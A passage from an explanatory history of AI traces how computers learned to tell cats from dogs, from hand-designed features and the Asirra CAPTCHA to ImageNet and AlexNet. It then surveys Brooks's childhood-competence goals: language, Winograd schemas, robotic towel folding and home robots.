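Drawing a box around each cat was harder, and the best AP for this in 2007 was 24%. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. For example, if both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one is 25 pixels too far to the left, they share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500. The overlap is 60%, so the box is correct. At 35 pixels too far, the overlap is 48% and the box is incorrect.

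The next year, Zhang, Sun and Tang did much better in *Cat Head Detection* by looking for only the head. They collected 10,000 photographs, mostly of cats facing the camera, and marked nine points by hand on each head: the two eyes, the mouth and six points on the ears. They used so many points because the eyes and ears of different cats can't all be lined up at once. When they rotated and scaled the pictures to line up the ears, the average picture had crisp ears and a blurry face. When they lined up the eyes instead, the face was clear but the outline of the head was blurred. A compromise between the two blurred everything somewhat.

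They therefore trained one detector on pictures aligned by the ears, to learn shape, and another on pictures aligned by the eyes, to learn texture. An SVM then combined their results. On 3,000 test photographs, the combined detector found 92% of the heads with 100 false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, the separate detectors and one trained on a compromise between the two alignments found between 74% and 78%. The features were again designed by hand, and compared the strength of edges in neighboring regions.

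Zhang and colleagues also tested their system on the cat photographs from the 2007 VOC contest, although few of those cats faced the camera and the contest required a box around the whole body. Their system had an AP of 36.4% when trained only on the contest's photographs, compared with the previous best of 24%, and 63.2% when trained on their larger collection. A detector that used HOG features and the same larger collection reached 42.7%. Better features helped a great deal, and additional labeled photographs helped at least as much.

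Cats and dogs remained difficult in the contest. Parkhi (2011), in *Classification, Detection and Segmentation of Deformable Animals in Images*, reports that the best systems of 2010 had an AP of 47.7% for locating cats and 37.2% for dogs, compared with 55% to 58% for bicycles, buses and airplanes. On the 2011 photographs, the deformable part model, which had done well on many kinds of object, had an AP of only 31.7% on cats and 22.1% on dogs, against 54% on bicycles, because cats and dogs take too many poses for its movable templates. The 2010 figures are the best of all entries and the 2011 figures are for one method, so the lower 2011 figures don't mean that the field went backward.

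### Starting from the head

Parkhi and collaborators at Oxford and Hyderabad found a way around this in *The truth about cats and dogs* (2011). They observed that a template can find an animal's head reliably even when it can't find the body, and that most animals have roughly the same color and texture all over. Their program first looked for the head with a deformable part model. It used the head's colors as a sample of the animal's coat, and the colors far from the head as a sample of the background. It then divided the photograph into animal and background, favoring boundaries along visible edges, and drew a box around the animal. This worked far better than whole-body templates and was about as accurate as the best systems in the contest.

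Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues built a new collection of 7,349 photographs for telling cats from dogs, with about 200 for each of 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds. In *Cats and Dogs* (2012), they compared what a program could learn from the shape of the face with what it could learn from fur.

The shape program ran a detector for cat faces and a detector for dog faces over the whole photograph and kept the highest score from each. An SVM then chose between cat and dog using only those two scores. This program scored 94.2%. The basic fur program counted how often each of 4,000 visual words appeared in the whole image and in each quarter, which gave 20,000 numbers, and it scored 82.6%. There were about twice as many dogs as cats, so Parkhi and colleagues averaged the accuracy for the two animals. A program that always answered "dog" would therefore have scored 50%.

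The fur program did better when it knew where the animal was. Separate counts for the head and for everything else raised its score to 85.1%, and adding separate counts for the body raised it to 87.8%. When people rather than the program outlined the animals, the score was 88.7%. Even with those outlines, the fur program made about twice as many mistakes as the shape program, which had far less information. Adding the fur counts to the shape program raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point, unless people supplied the outlines.

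The most useful guidance a person could give a program of that period was to focus on the animal's face. Infants also rely on the head, but the programs did not learn to do this on their own. Parkhi and colleagues chose the head as the part to detect, and people drew a box around it in the training photographs.

The collection was easier than ordinary snapshots in some respects, because the researchers had dropped photographs that were poorly lit, had the pet off center or showed it wearing clothes. They kept less than a tenth of what they had downloaded. Asirra provided a better test. Without further training, the shape program scored 92.9% on 24,990 Asirra photographs, only 1.3 points lower than on the first collection. A program that relied on the habits of particular photographers should have lost much more when it moved from pet owners' pictures to those taken by animal shelters. This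 is good evidence that the shape program had learned something about the faces of cats and dogs, which is hard to establish for Golle's program.

### Could computers make the distinction at all?

These are the results on Asirra's photographs, with the corresponding pass rates for a set of 12:

| Method | Photographs right | Sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 0.02% |
| File size alone (Hernandez-Castro and colleagues) | 57.8% | 0.14% |
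| What experts thought difficult to beat in 2007 | 60% | 0.2% |
| Color and texture (Golle) | 82.7% | 10.3% |
| Shape of the face (Parkhi and colleagues) | 92.9% | 42% |
| People (Elson and colleagues) | about 99.97% | 99.6% |

The claim that a computer could not tell cats from dogs "at all" was false by March 2008 at the latest. It was probably already false when Hawkins and Blakeslee published it in 2004, since SVMs and simple color features were available, although nobody seems to have tried them on a collection like Asirra's by then. The claim that computers were nowhere near human ability was true throughout the period. Golle's program was wrong about one photograph in six and Parkhi's about one in 14, while people were wrong about perhaps one in 3,000. The difference is more obvious in the pass rates than in a comparison of 92.9% with nearly 100% accuracy. The gap narrowed sharply soon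 afterward. *On Binary Classification with Single-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives 98.9% as the top score in a later contest with the same photographs.

All of these figures are for choosing between two animals, which is the easiest version of the task for a computer. Golle's program could answer only "cat" or "dog", even if the photograph showed neither. The push-button task in Hawkins and Blakeslee's milder version is closer to the first VOC task. The best AP for cats on that task in 2007 was 58.8%, and no program could have pushed the button reliably, which supports their claim that this was "difficult or impossible" for a computer of the day.

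The tests measured whether a program could recognize a cat by its appearance, not whether it had any concept of what a cat is. Parkhi's shape program reduced each photograph to one score for cat faces and one for dog faces, and it would have worked just as well with the labels "A" and "B".

A program's strengths could also be quite different from a child's. Parkhi and colleagues' best fully automatic system identified the correct breed out of 37 in 57% of photographs, compared with about 3% for guessing. Few five-year-olds could do that, and even owners often posted pictures under the wrong breed. The system recognized 82% of the Sphynx cats, which are hairless, but only 4% of the American pit bull terriers.

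## What was missing: computing power, data or method?

Parkhi and colleagues had to design their program to look for the animal's head. Within two years, a program with no such instruction built in classified 98.9% of Asirra's photographs correctly.

Kaggle, a website that runs contests in data analysis, had published 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs with labels and 12,500 without. Entrants trained their programs on the labeled ones and submitted answers for the rest. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, the winner was Pierre Sermanet, a former student of LeCun's, who used OverFeat, a convolutional network library he had written during his PhD. With that accuracy, a program passes a set of 12 photographs with probability

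0.989¹² ≈ 0.88,

compared with 42% for Parkhi's program and 10% for Golle's. The "major advance in machine vision" that Elson and colleagues had set aside in 2007 had arrived, and a test that programs pass seven times out of eight is useless to a website. In *RE: web-security technologies, CAPTCHA, v1*, a September 2014 message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, a contributor already called Asirra an older project and noted that it didn't suit people who rely on screen readers. Microsoft shut it down that October, possibly for reasons unrelated to the contest.

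People have credited this advance to faster computers, larger collections of labeled photographs and better methods. All three improved between 2004 and 2014, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed, but several results from those years provide some evidence.

### A million labeled photographs

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built the Caltech101 dataset first, checking its roughly 9,000 pictures herself over a few months. In 2007, at Princeton, she started on ImageNet, which was far larger. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the idea to an estimate that an average person recognizes about 30,000 kinds of object. Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things.

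Web search engines easily supplied candidate pictures for ImageNet, but people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people around the world for small online tasks, cut the time to two years, even with three people looking at each of 14 million images. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea too far, and when the team published ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a talk.

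From 2010, Li's group ran a yearly contest using part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. Each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several things, so a program could give five answers and was counted as right if any matched the label. The contest's usual score, the top-5 error, is the share of test photographs for which none of the five answers matched the label.

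### The network that won in 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network as having eight layers with adjustable weights.

The network received a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, unaltered except that an average had been subtracted. Its first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colors. At each position, a filter multiplied the 363 pixel values it covered by its 363 weights and added the results. If the total was negative, the network replaced it with zero. The filter then moved four pixels along and repeated this until it had covered 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. Because the weights were the same everywhere, a filter that responded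 to the edge of an ear did so wherever the ear was.

Four more layers of filters worked the same way, each on the output of the layer before it. After some of the filter layers, the network kept only the largest response in each neighborhood, as the Los Alamos system did. In the last three layers, each unit took a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer instead of applying a filter. Each of the 1,000 units in the final layer gave the probability of one category.

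No person chose the filters. All 60 million weights started as random numbers, and training set them.

The two-pixel example from earlier shows how. Subtracting 120 from each brightness value and dividing by 40 turns the striped cat into (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the plain dog into (0, 0). Each of the two units in a tiny network computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The network's score is the sum of their outputs, and it should be 2 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

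Suppose the random weights are 0.5 and 0.1 for one unit, and −0.3 and 0.2 for the other. For the cat (1, −1), the units give 0.4 and 0, so the score is 0.4 and the squared error is (0.4 − 2)² = 2.56. Calculus shows that the error falls at a rate of 3.2 as the 0.5 goes up or as the 0.1 goes down. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step of one tenth of that rate, the first unit's weights become 0.82 and −0.22, the score rises to 1.04 and the error drops to 0.92.

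The unit has started to subtract one pixel from its neighbor, although nobody programmed it to. Training on the cat (−1, 1) pushes the other unit toward the opposite subtraction. Together the two units learn to compute something close to |x₁ − x₂|, the feature that a person previously had to devise.

In a network with several layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation, a procedure that became popular in the 1980s, works backward from the error at the output, multiplying the effects of successive layers. In one pass, it finds the direction in which to adjust every weight. The Toronto group adjusted the weights after every 128 photographs and went through the whole training set about 90 times. This took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, sold mainly for video games.

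Sixty million weights and 1.2 million photographs make 50 weights per photograph. That is far fewer than the 245 or so of the network LeCun described in 2009, which had only Caltech101 to learn from, but still enough for the network to memorize its training pictures. The Toronto group fought this in two main ways:

- They trained on random 224-by-224 pieces of pictures that measured 256 by 256, and on mirror images of those pieces, which multiplied the number of possible training pictures by 2,048. They also varied the color and strength of the lighting. This taught the network directly that a cat is still a cat when it moves a few pixels or someone changes the lamp.
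- They switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers each time the network saw a picture, a technique called dropout. No unit could rely on a particular partner being there, so each had to learn something useful in many combinations.

People therefore still contributed a good deal of knowledge about images: that neighboring pixels belong together, that position matters little, and that light varies. They also supplied every label, but they no longer chose the features.

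### The same photographs with different methods

The contest supplied about the same number of training photographs every year, so we can compare methods while holding the amount of data roughly fixed. These are the lowest top-5 errors of programs that used only the supplied photographs. The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

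| Year | Lowest error | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Learned (best hand-designed entry: 26.2%) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Learned |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Learned |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Learned |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Learned |

In 2012 the best entry with hand-designed features did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, though the organizers had changed some of the categories, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. More than a million labeled photographs had been available for three contests, and the standard methods were no longer improving much with them. The Toronto entry used the same photographs and made 37% fewer errors than the best entry with hand-designed features. It averaged the answers of five similar networks, but a single network, with an error rate of 18.2%, would still have won easily.

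So data alone was not enough, and neither was the method alone, given how badly LeCun's convolutional network had done with the few photographs in Caltech101. Beyond a million photographs, though, more data helped only modestly. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced a network's error from 18.2% to 16.6% by first training it on all 15 million pictures in ImageNet. The often-quoted 15.3% error for the 2012 entry comes partly from two networks that had this extra training.

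The organizers found something similar for the harder task of drawing boxes around objects. A program from the University of Amsterdam had an average precision of 22.6% in 2013. Using the larger training set of 2014, with no other changes, raised this to 26.3%, and a better method trained on the same larger set reached 32.0%.

By 2014 nearly every team used convolutional networks. The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017. By then the error was less than half of the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives for a trained person. Doing well on the test depends on knowing the names of 1,000 categories, some of which are breeds of dog, so the lower error doesn't mean the networks saw better than people in general.

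### The same classifier with different features

Two posts by the data-science blog FastML, whose team entered the Kaggle contest, come closer to isolating what had been missing. In *Classifying images with a pre-trained deep network*, the team took a version of OverFeat already trained on ImageNet and ran it on the contest's 25,000 labeled photographs without further training. The network labeled the photographs with ImageNet's categories, such as "Egyptian cat" or "tabby", and the team counted any kind of cat as "cat" and any kind of dog as "dog". It was right 86.5% of the time. For about 700 photographs, it gave a label that was neither, such as "weasel", "hamster", "wallet" or "lens cap".

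Golle's program had scored 82.7% after training on 8,000 of Asirra's photographs. OverFeat did better without seeing one, and it was attempting the more difficult task of naming anything at all. (It had seen many other cats and dogs in ImageNet, of course.)

FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* explains that the team then removed the network's last layer and used the 4,096 numbers that had fed into it as features. They trained simple classifiers on these features, including one that only takes a weighted sum, like the simplest SVM. Their models correctly classified 97% to 98% of the photographs held back from training, and a vote among nine models placed eighth out of 215 entrants. A perfect score was probably impossible, since at least four of the pictures were placeholders reading "no photo available".

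The last step here was no more sophisticated than the one used in 2008, and all of the improvement came from the features. In DiCarlo and Cox's terms, the network had untangled the images enough for a flat boundary to separate cats from dogs. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw the same thing in their own network. Photographs that produced similar values across the 4,096 numbers in its last hidden layer showed, for example, dogs in many different poses, although their pixels had little in common.

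The untangling evidently takes many layers. The 96 filters in the first layer of the Toronto network became stripes at various angles and blobs of color, similar to hand-designed templates. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error by about two percentage points when the network had only one guess, although those layers held a very small share of its weights.

### Ten million frames without labels

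At about the same time, Google ran an experiment with far more computing power and mostly without labels. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion adjustable connections, trained on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to rebuild the frames from its own features, much as in sparse coding. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

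The researchers then looked for a unit that responded to cats. They tested how well each unit's response separated Zhang's 2008 set of 10,000 cat-head photographs from 18,409 pictures of other things. The best unit was right 74.8% of the time. Always answering "no cat" would have been right 64.8% of the time, and the best unit in an untrained copy of the network reached 66.0%.

Le and colleagues' network became famous as the computer that discovered cats by itself, and in a way it did. It was trained without labels showing which frames contained a cat, yet one unit came to respond most strongly to cats, presumably because they are so common on YouTube. A similar unit for faces did better, at 81.7%, and fell to 72.5% when the researchers removed frames with faces from the training set. But the cat unit scored only ten points higher than giving the same answer for every picture, which is a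 modest result. The researchers also chose the best unit and the best of 20 cutoffs using the same photographs they scored it on, which raises the figure a little. They also needed labeled pictures to find out that the unit responded to cats.

The experiment is more informative as a test of computing power. Le and colleagues went on to train their network with labels on about 9 million ImageNet photographs in some 10,000 categories. Its first choice of category was correct in 19.2% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the best earlier method. A slightly enlarged version of the Toronto network scored 32.6% on the same collection, though with a different split into training and test pictures. Google's network had about 17 times as many adjustable connections as the standard Toronto network, but it did not reuse its filters across the image, so it had to learn separately what a cat's ear looks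 like in each place. Convolution and a few well-chosen training methods improved accuracy more than a cluster of 1,000 machines did.

The unlabeled frames helped somewhat, since the same network scored 16.1% without them. Labels helped much more, and most researchers concentrated on them for the next few years.

### How much computing did it take?

Some people had estimated how fast a computer must be to match a human brain. Moravec's 1998 estimate was that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to do what the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which implied 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Roadrunner, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, fell between the two.

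In November 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons with about 9 trillion connections, roughly the size of a cat's cortex. It ran on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Henry Markram, who led a rival project to simulate brain tissue in detail, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the claim was a hoax. He objected that IBM had reduced each neuron to a point, without the branches and ion channels of a real one, and that the simulation was nowhere near as complex as even an ant's brain.

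Markram may have been right about biology, but such simulations could not recognize cats because they lacked useful values for their weights, not because they lacked realism. The 2012 network had useful weights, although its units were cruder still and it had only 650,000 of them, about one for every 2,500 neurons in IBM's simulation. Until someone has worked out how to set the connections between simulated neurons, the number a computer can simulate is a very poor guide to what they can do.

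Based on its layer sizes, the Toronto network needs about 724 million multiplications and as many additions to classify one picture, or 1.45 billion operations in total. According to figures in Hawkins and Blakeslee's book, an ordinary processor of 2004 performed about a billion steps a second. If each operation takes one step, that processor could have run the finished network on a photograph in about a second and a half. An ordinary computer could therefore have told a cat from a dog if it had been given the right values for the network's 60 million parameters.

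Finding those numbers took much more work. Calculating how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much arithmetic as producing an answer, so each training picture costs three times 1.45 billion operations. For 1.2 million photographs and 90 passes, the total is

3 × 1.45 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

At Roadrunner's 1.105 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, this would have taken 425 seconds, or about seven minutes. The 26-teraflop Jaguar of 2005 would have needed only about five hours.

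These figures greatly overstate how well the supercomputers would have done. They are based on training at the machine's full speed, which was not possible. The network adjusted its weights after every 128 photographs, and Roadrunner had 278 racks, so there would have been less than one photograph per rack between adjustments. Most of the machine would have been idle or waiting for messages from the rest. The figures also cover only one run of one network, while the winning entry averaged five networks. They exclude the failed attempts, the writing of the program and the two years of labeling. The Toronto group had to choose the number of layers, the size of the filters and the size of each training step mostly by trial and error, and they lowered the step size by hand during training.

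Even at 1% of its rated speed, Roadrunner would have finished a run in 12 hours, faster than the two graphics cards. The largest computers of 2008 were therefore powerful enough, and Hawkins was right that they did not need more speed.

### Why it took until 2012

AI as Normal Technology says instead that computer vision had to wait for graphics cards. This is compatible with the calculation above, because the people who wanted to train neural networks did not have Roadrunner. The two cards averaged about a trillion operations a second over five and a half days, roughly a thousandth of Roadrunner's speed, but a graduate student could use them all week and start again the next week if the result was bad.

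Nvidia had made this practical in 2006 by announcing CUDA, a system that lets programmers use its graphics cards for other kinds of arithmetic. According to Understanding AI, the cards trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have. A run that took less than a week on the cards would therefore have taken several years on an ordinary processor. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 study, found that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterward.

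Better methods can substitute for much of this computing power. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer networks until they matched the accuracy of the 2012 one. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, while hardware had become about 11 times more efficient over the same period. (The figure would be 30 if the 2012 network's training had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, when it was almost as accurate.) With the methods of 2019, the two cards would have needed about three hours, and a processor a few hundred times slower would have needed a month or two. So somebody with an ordinary computer in the late 2000s could probably have trained such a network, given ImageNet and a decade's worth of later discoveries. But researchers made those discoveries by running many experiments on fast cards, so the discoveries are hard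 to count as an alternative to computing power.

The central ideas of the 2012 network were much older. Understanding AI points out that its design differed little from that of the networks LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while the 2012 network had eight layers and 60 million. Some additions did matter. Setting negative responses to zero, instead of following the smooth curves most people had used, let a small test network learn six times faster, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Dropout was also new, but neither change would have surprised a researcher in 1990 very much.

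In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues say that the networks of the 1980s disappointed people because they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation. In the epilogue they call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". This seems right for recognizing objects in general. Nobody could have labeled millions of photographs in 1995, when the web had few photographs and Mechanical Turk did not exist.

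Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for cats and dogs, because Microsoft already had access to Petfinder's three million labeled pictures of them in 2007. But a cat-or-dog label carries only one bit of information, compared with about 10 bits for a label chosen from 1,000 categories, so the three million labels held about a quarter as much information as the 1.2 million in the ImageNet contest. A network trained on the Petfinder pictures alone might have learned poorer features, though it would still have had several hundred times more pictures than Golle's SVMs used.

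In 2007 the photographs existed, the largest computers were fast enough, and backpropagation had been in textbooks for years, but people saw no reason to put them together. Most vision researchers believed that a system needed careful design by someone who understood the task. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. The belief was reasonable at the time, given how well hand-designed features were doing on the standard tests. Hawkins and George wrote in 2007 that there were no viable algorithms for visual recognition, although LeCun's networks had been reading bank checks for a decade. Researchers needed ImageNet and a pair of graphics cards to find out that the same algorithm could also recognize cats.

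## Which other everyday abilities did machines lack, and which do they still lack?

By 2012 a network could recognize a cat, but Hawkins's list of things that a five-year-old could do and a computer couldn't also included understanding speech and playing catch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a longer list, with an age for each ability. Brooks directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He set researchers four goals. They were to build machines that could:

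- recognize objects as well as a two-year-old
- understand language as well as a four-year-old
- use their hands as skillfully as a six-year-old
- understand other people as well as an eight-year-old

Brooks seems to have assembled the list over several years. In 2001 he wrote a short piece for a magazine feature that opened with Dario's *Who Wants a Nosy Butler?* (2001). In his piece he complained that small children recognize objects easily, while robots do it "pathetically". By about 2005 he was naming two of the goals, object recognition and dexterity, according to Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*. Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Robotics* (2007), a summary of a radio program from that January, lists the same two. All four goals were in print by May 16, 2007, a month after Hawkins's article, when Kurzweil Library's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007)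 quoted them from the news site CNET.

The wording has hardly changed since. Discover's 2010 panel discussion, *The Rise of the Machines Is Not Going as We Expected*, has "8- or 9-year-old" in place of eight-year-old. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), Brooks explained that he meant general competence, as judged by people who had spent a lot of time with a machine, rather than a test score. A program may pass a test and be able to do nothing else, whereas a child who passes can usually do many related things.

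Networks like the one that won in 2012 could name objects, but this met only part of the goal Brooks had set for object recognition. A two-year-old can identify a chair with an unusual number of legs, judge whether a rock could be used as a seat, and recognize giraffes for life after seeing one drawing. Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* describes a vision system for cars that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign because of a few pieces of black and white tape on it.

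### Language and everyday knowledge

Brooks told the 2010 panel that people hardly have to simplify their grammar for a four-year-old, and that speech systems of the time were much worse at understanding people. A four-year-old can also follow unfinished sentences and keep track of what people said several minutes ago. Much of this depends on unstated knowledge, the other sense of "common sense".

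The most ambitious attempt to give a machine that knowledge was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. Lenat's staff wrote down everyday facts and rules by hand, in a formal language based on logic. Suppose they have entered these three:

1. Every cat is an animal.
2. No animal can be in two places at once.
3. The vet's office and the living room are different places.

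If someone adds to Cyc that Tibby is a cat and is at the vet's office, the program can derive that Tibby is not in the living room, so nobody has to enter such facts for each cat. By 2006 Cyc held more than two million entries, but it still couldn't follow a conversation as a four-year-old does.

Part of the trouble was that general facts about cats have exceptions. Cats usually have four legs and hate water, but some have lost a leg and some like water. Each exception required another rule, as the exceptions to pointed ears had.

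Translating English into logic was probably the bigger problem. Brooks borrows an example from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in which "The telephone is working" means that it functions, while "The electrician is working" means that a person is doing a job. A program needs some information about telephones and electricians before it can choose the right entry for "working", which is much like the problem with noses and muzzles. Cyc could reason about a situation once a person had translated it into Cyc's language, but nobody could write a dependable procedure for the translation.

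A machine could also store a vast number of facts and still make odd mistakes. In February 2011 IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for two of the show's greatest champions, but it answered one clue in the category "U.S. Cities" with "Toronto", a Canadian city.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, wanted a test that a program could not pass by looking up facts. His proposal from 2010, published the next year, was the Winograd schema, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The best-known schema is this pair of sentences:

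- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The program has to identify what "it" refers to. Suppose the trophy is 50 centimeters long and the suitcase is 40. If "it" is too large, making it smaller would solve the problem. Shrinking the trophy to 35 centimeters would work, but shrinking the suitcase would make the problem worse, so "it" is the trophy. In the other sentence, making "it" larger would solve the problem. Only a larger suitcase would help, so "it" is the suitcase.

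Readers do this without noticing. A program can't rely on a simple trick, because the two sentences differ by only one word but have different answers. A program that always picks the most recently mentioned object, for example, will be right about one sentence and wrong about the other. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program should score 50%.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that people get about 95% of Winograd schemas right, while programs of 2011 did little better than 50%. In the only formal contest, in 2016, six programs tried 60 similar puzzles taken mostly from published books, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge their developers had entered by hand. The developers had entered only what the published examples required, and the programs did no better than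 chance on new ones.

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first program to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018. Another program reached 72.5% in May 2019, and a third reached 90.1% that November. As with cats, nobody had written down the knowledge these programs needed. They used language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from enormous amounts of text, and their developers also trained them on puzzles of the same kind.

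Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom built the test with Levesque, say the 90.1% score didn't show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of puzzle. Some of the sentences did turn out to have shortcuts. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". A program can work out that "it" is the old house without knowing anything about moving, because "moving out of his old house" is a common phrase and "moving out of his new house" is not.

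Such shortcuts can't account for much of the score, though, because researchers found them in only 37 of the 273 sentences. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would average 155 correct answers, or 57%. A more worrying problem is that the models' training text may have included the test sentences or discussions of them. Scores dropped significantly when other researchers corrected for this, loose scoring and remaining flaws in the sentences. Many models that chose the right answer also could not identify the right explanation.

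Ignoring those drops would be too generous, but 90.1% is hard to reach without at least a patchy grasp of some of the relevant knowledge.

By 2026 ordinary language models can explain why it is the trophy that's too large, and can answer follow-up questions about it. Their explanations prove little, since hundreds of articles discuss this example. A fairer test would use sentences that no model could have read, such as the 60 schemas that Davis wrote in 2015 and had still not published in 2022. But people now hold long conversations with these models, full of idioms, unfinished sentences and hypotheticals, on subjects nobody prepared the models for. That is close to what Brooks meant by competence. The four-year-old Brooks described can also tell from people's eyes and tone who is talking to whom in a group, which depends on watching people as much as on language.

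### Folding a towel

Brooks wrote in 2008 that six-year-olds can tie shoelaces, pick up playing cards from a table and handle unfamiliar objects in a pocket by touch. Robots could do at most one of these things, and only with a very particular object.

Two years later, a team at Berkeley led by Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and Pieter Abbeel had a robot fold towels it had never seen before. The two-armed robot picked a towel from a pile, turned it in front of a pair of cameras until it found two adjacent corners, and then folded it on a table (Ness, 2010, *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*). It succeeded in all 50 trials, with towels of various sizes, colors and materials.

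The towel-folding robot was also extremely slow. *Model Predictive Control for Dynamic Cloth Manipulation* (2022) reports that it took almost 25 minutes per towel. The robot spent much of that time looking for the towel's corners. In the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), Abbeel says that matching the pixels of two camera images took two or three seconds. The robot needed many pairs of images, so finding one corner could take five minutes, and then it had to start again for the other.

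The hard part was getting the robot to detect how the towel was lying. Maitin-Shepard told Ness that standard factory techniques could fold it after that. A crumpled towel, like a cat, can take an endless number of shapes, and the vision programs of the time worked best on rigid objects.

Learning made folding much faster. In *SpeedFolding*, Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 4,300 actions, some labeled by people and the rest tried out by the robot. From an overhead picture of a crumpled garment, the network chose an action, such as flinging the garment flat, and where each of the two grippers should take hold. The robot took less than two minutes on average to fold a T-shirt and succeeded 93% of the time. The garment had to stand out clearly from the table, and a person specified where the folds should go.

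### Robots in other people's homes

A six-year-old can help with the laundry in a house they have never visited. In September 2026, the company Figure tested whether its humanoid robots could tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% without Figure's collection of data on human behavior. The company plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026).

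A robot can be good at every step of a chore, such as making a bed, and still often fail to finish it. If a chore has ten steps and the robot's mistakes are independent, a 56% success rate for the whole chore means each step works about 94% of the time. To finish 99% of chores, the robot would need each step to work 99.9% of the time.

Success also varies enormously between tasks that seem about equally easy to a person. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), from November, tested robot programs in simulation, on arrangements of objects that the developers had kept hidden. These are some of the success rates before and after a round of improvement:

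| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59.1% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86.4% |
| Fasten screws | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| Fold clothes | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| Make toast | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Insert a key | 0% | 18.2% |
| Pack objects into a box | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

Robots do better when they have practiced the task. In *WLA³* (2026), a real robot trained on demonstrations of six tasks succeeded 81.9% of the time after researchers changed the lighting, the background or the position of the objects. But changes in the surroundings can still reduce performance sharply. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, one program scored 53.9% in conditions like those of its training and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

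CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that startups were beginning to test humanoids for home use and that experts expected wider adoption to take years. None of these tests included safely picking up a cat, which Brooks's six-year-old can also do.

### What other people believe

By the age of eight, children understand that other people may know less than they do, or believe something false. Psychologists test this with the false-belief task. In Brooks's version, a child and another person both see a toy elephant in box A. The other person leaves, and the experimenter moves the elephant to box B. The child then has to say where the person will look for the elephant when they return. The right answer is box A. Most children answer correctly by about five, so the task covers only a small part of what Brooks was asking for.

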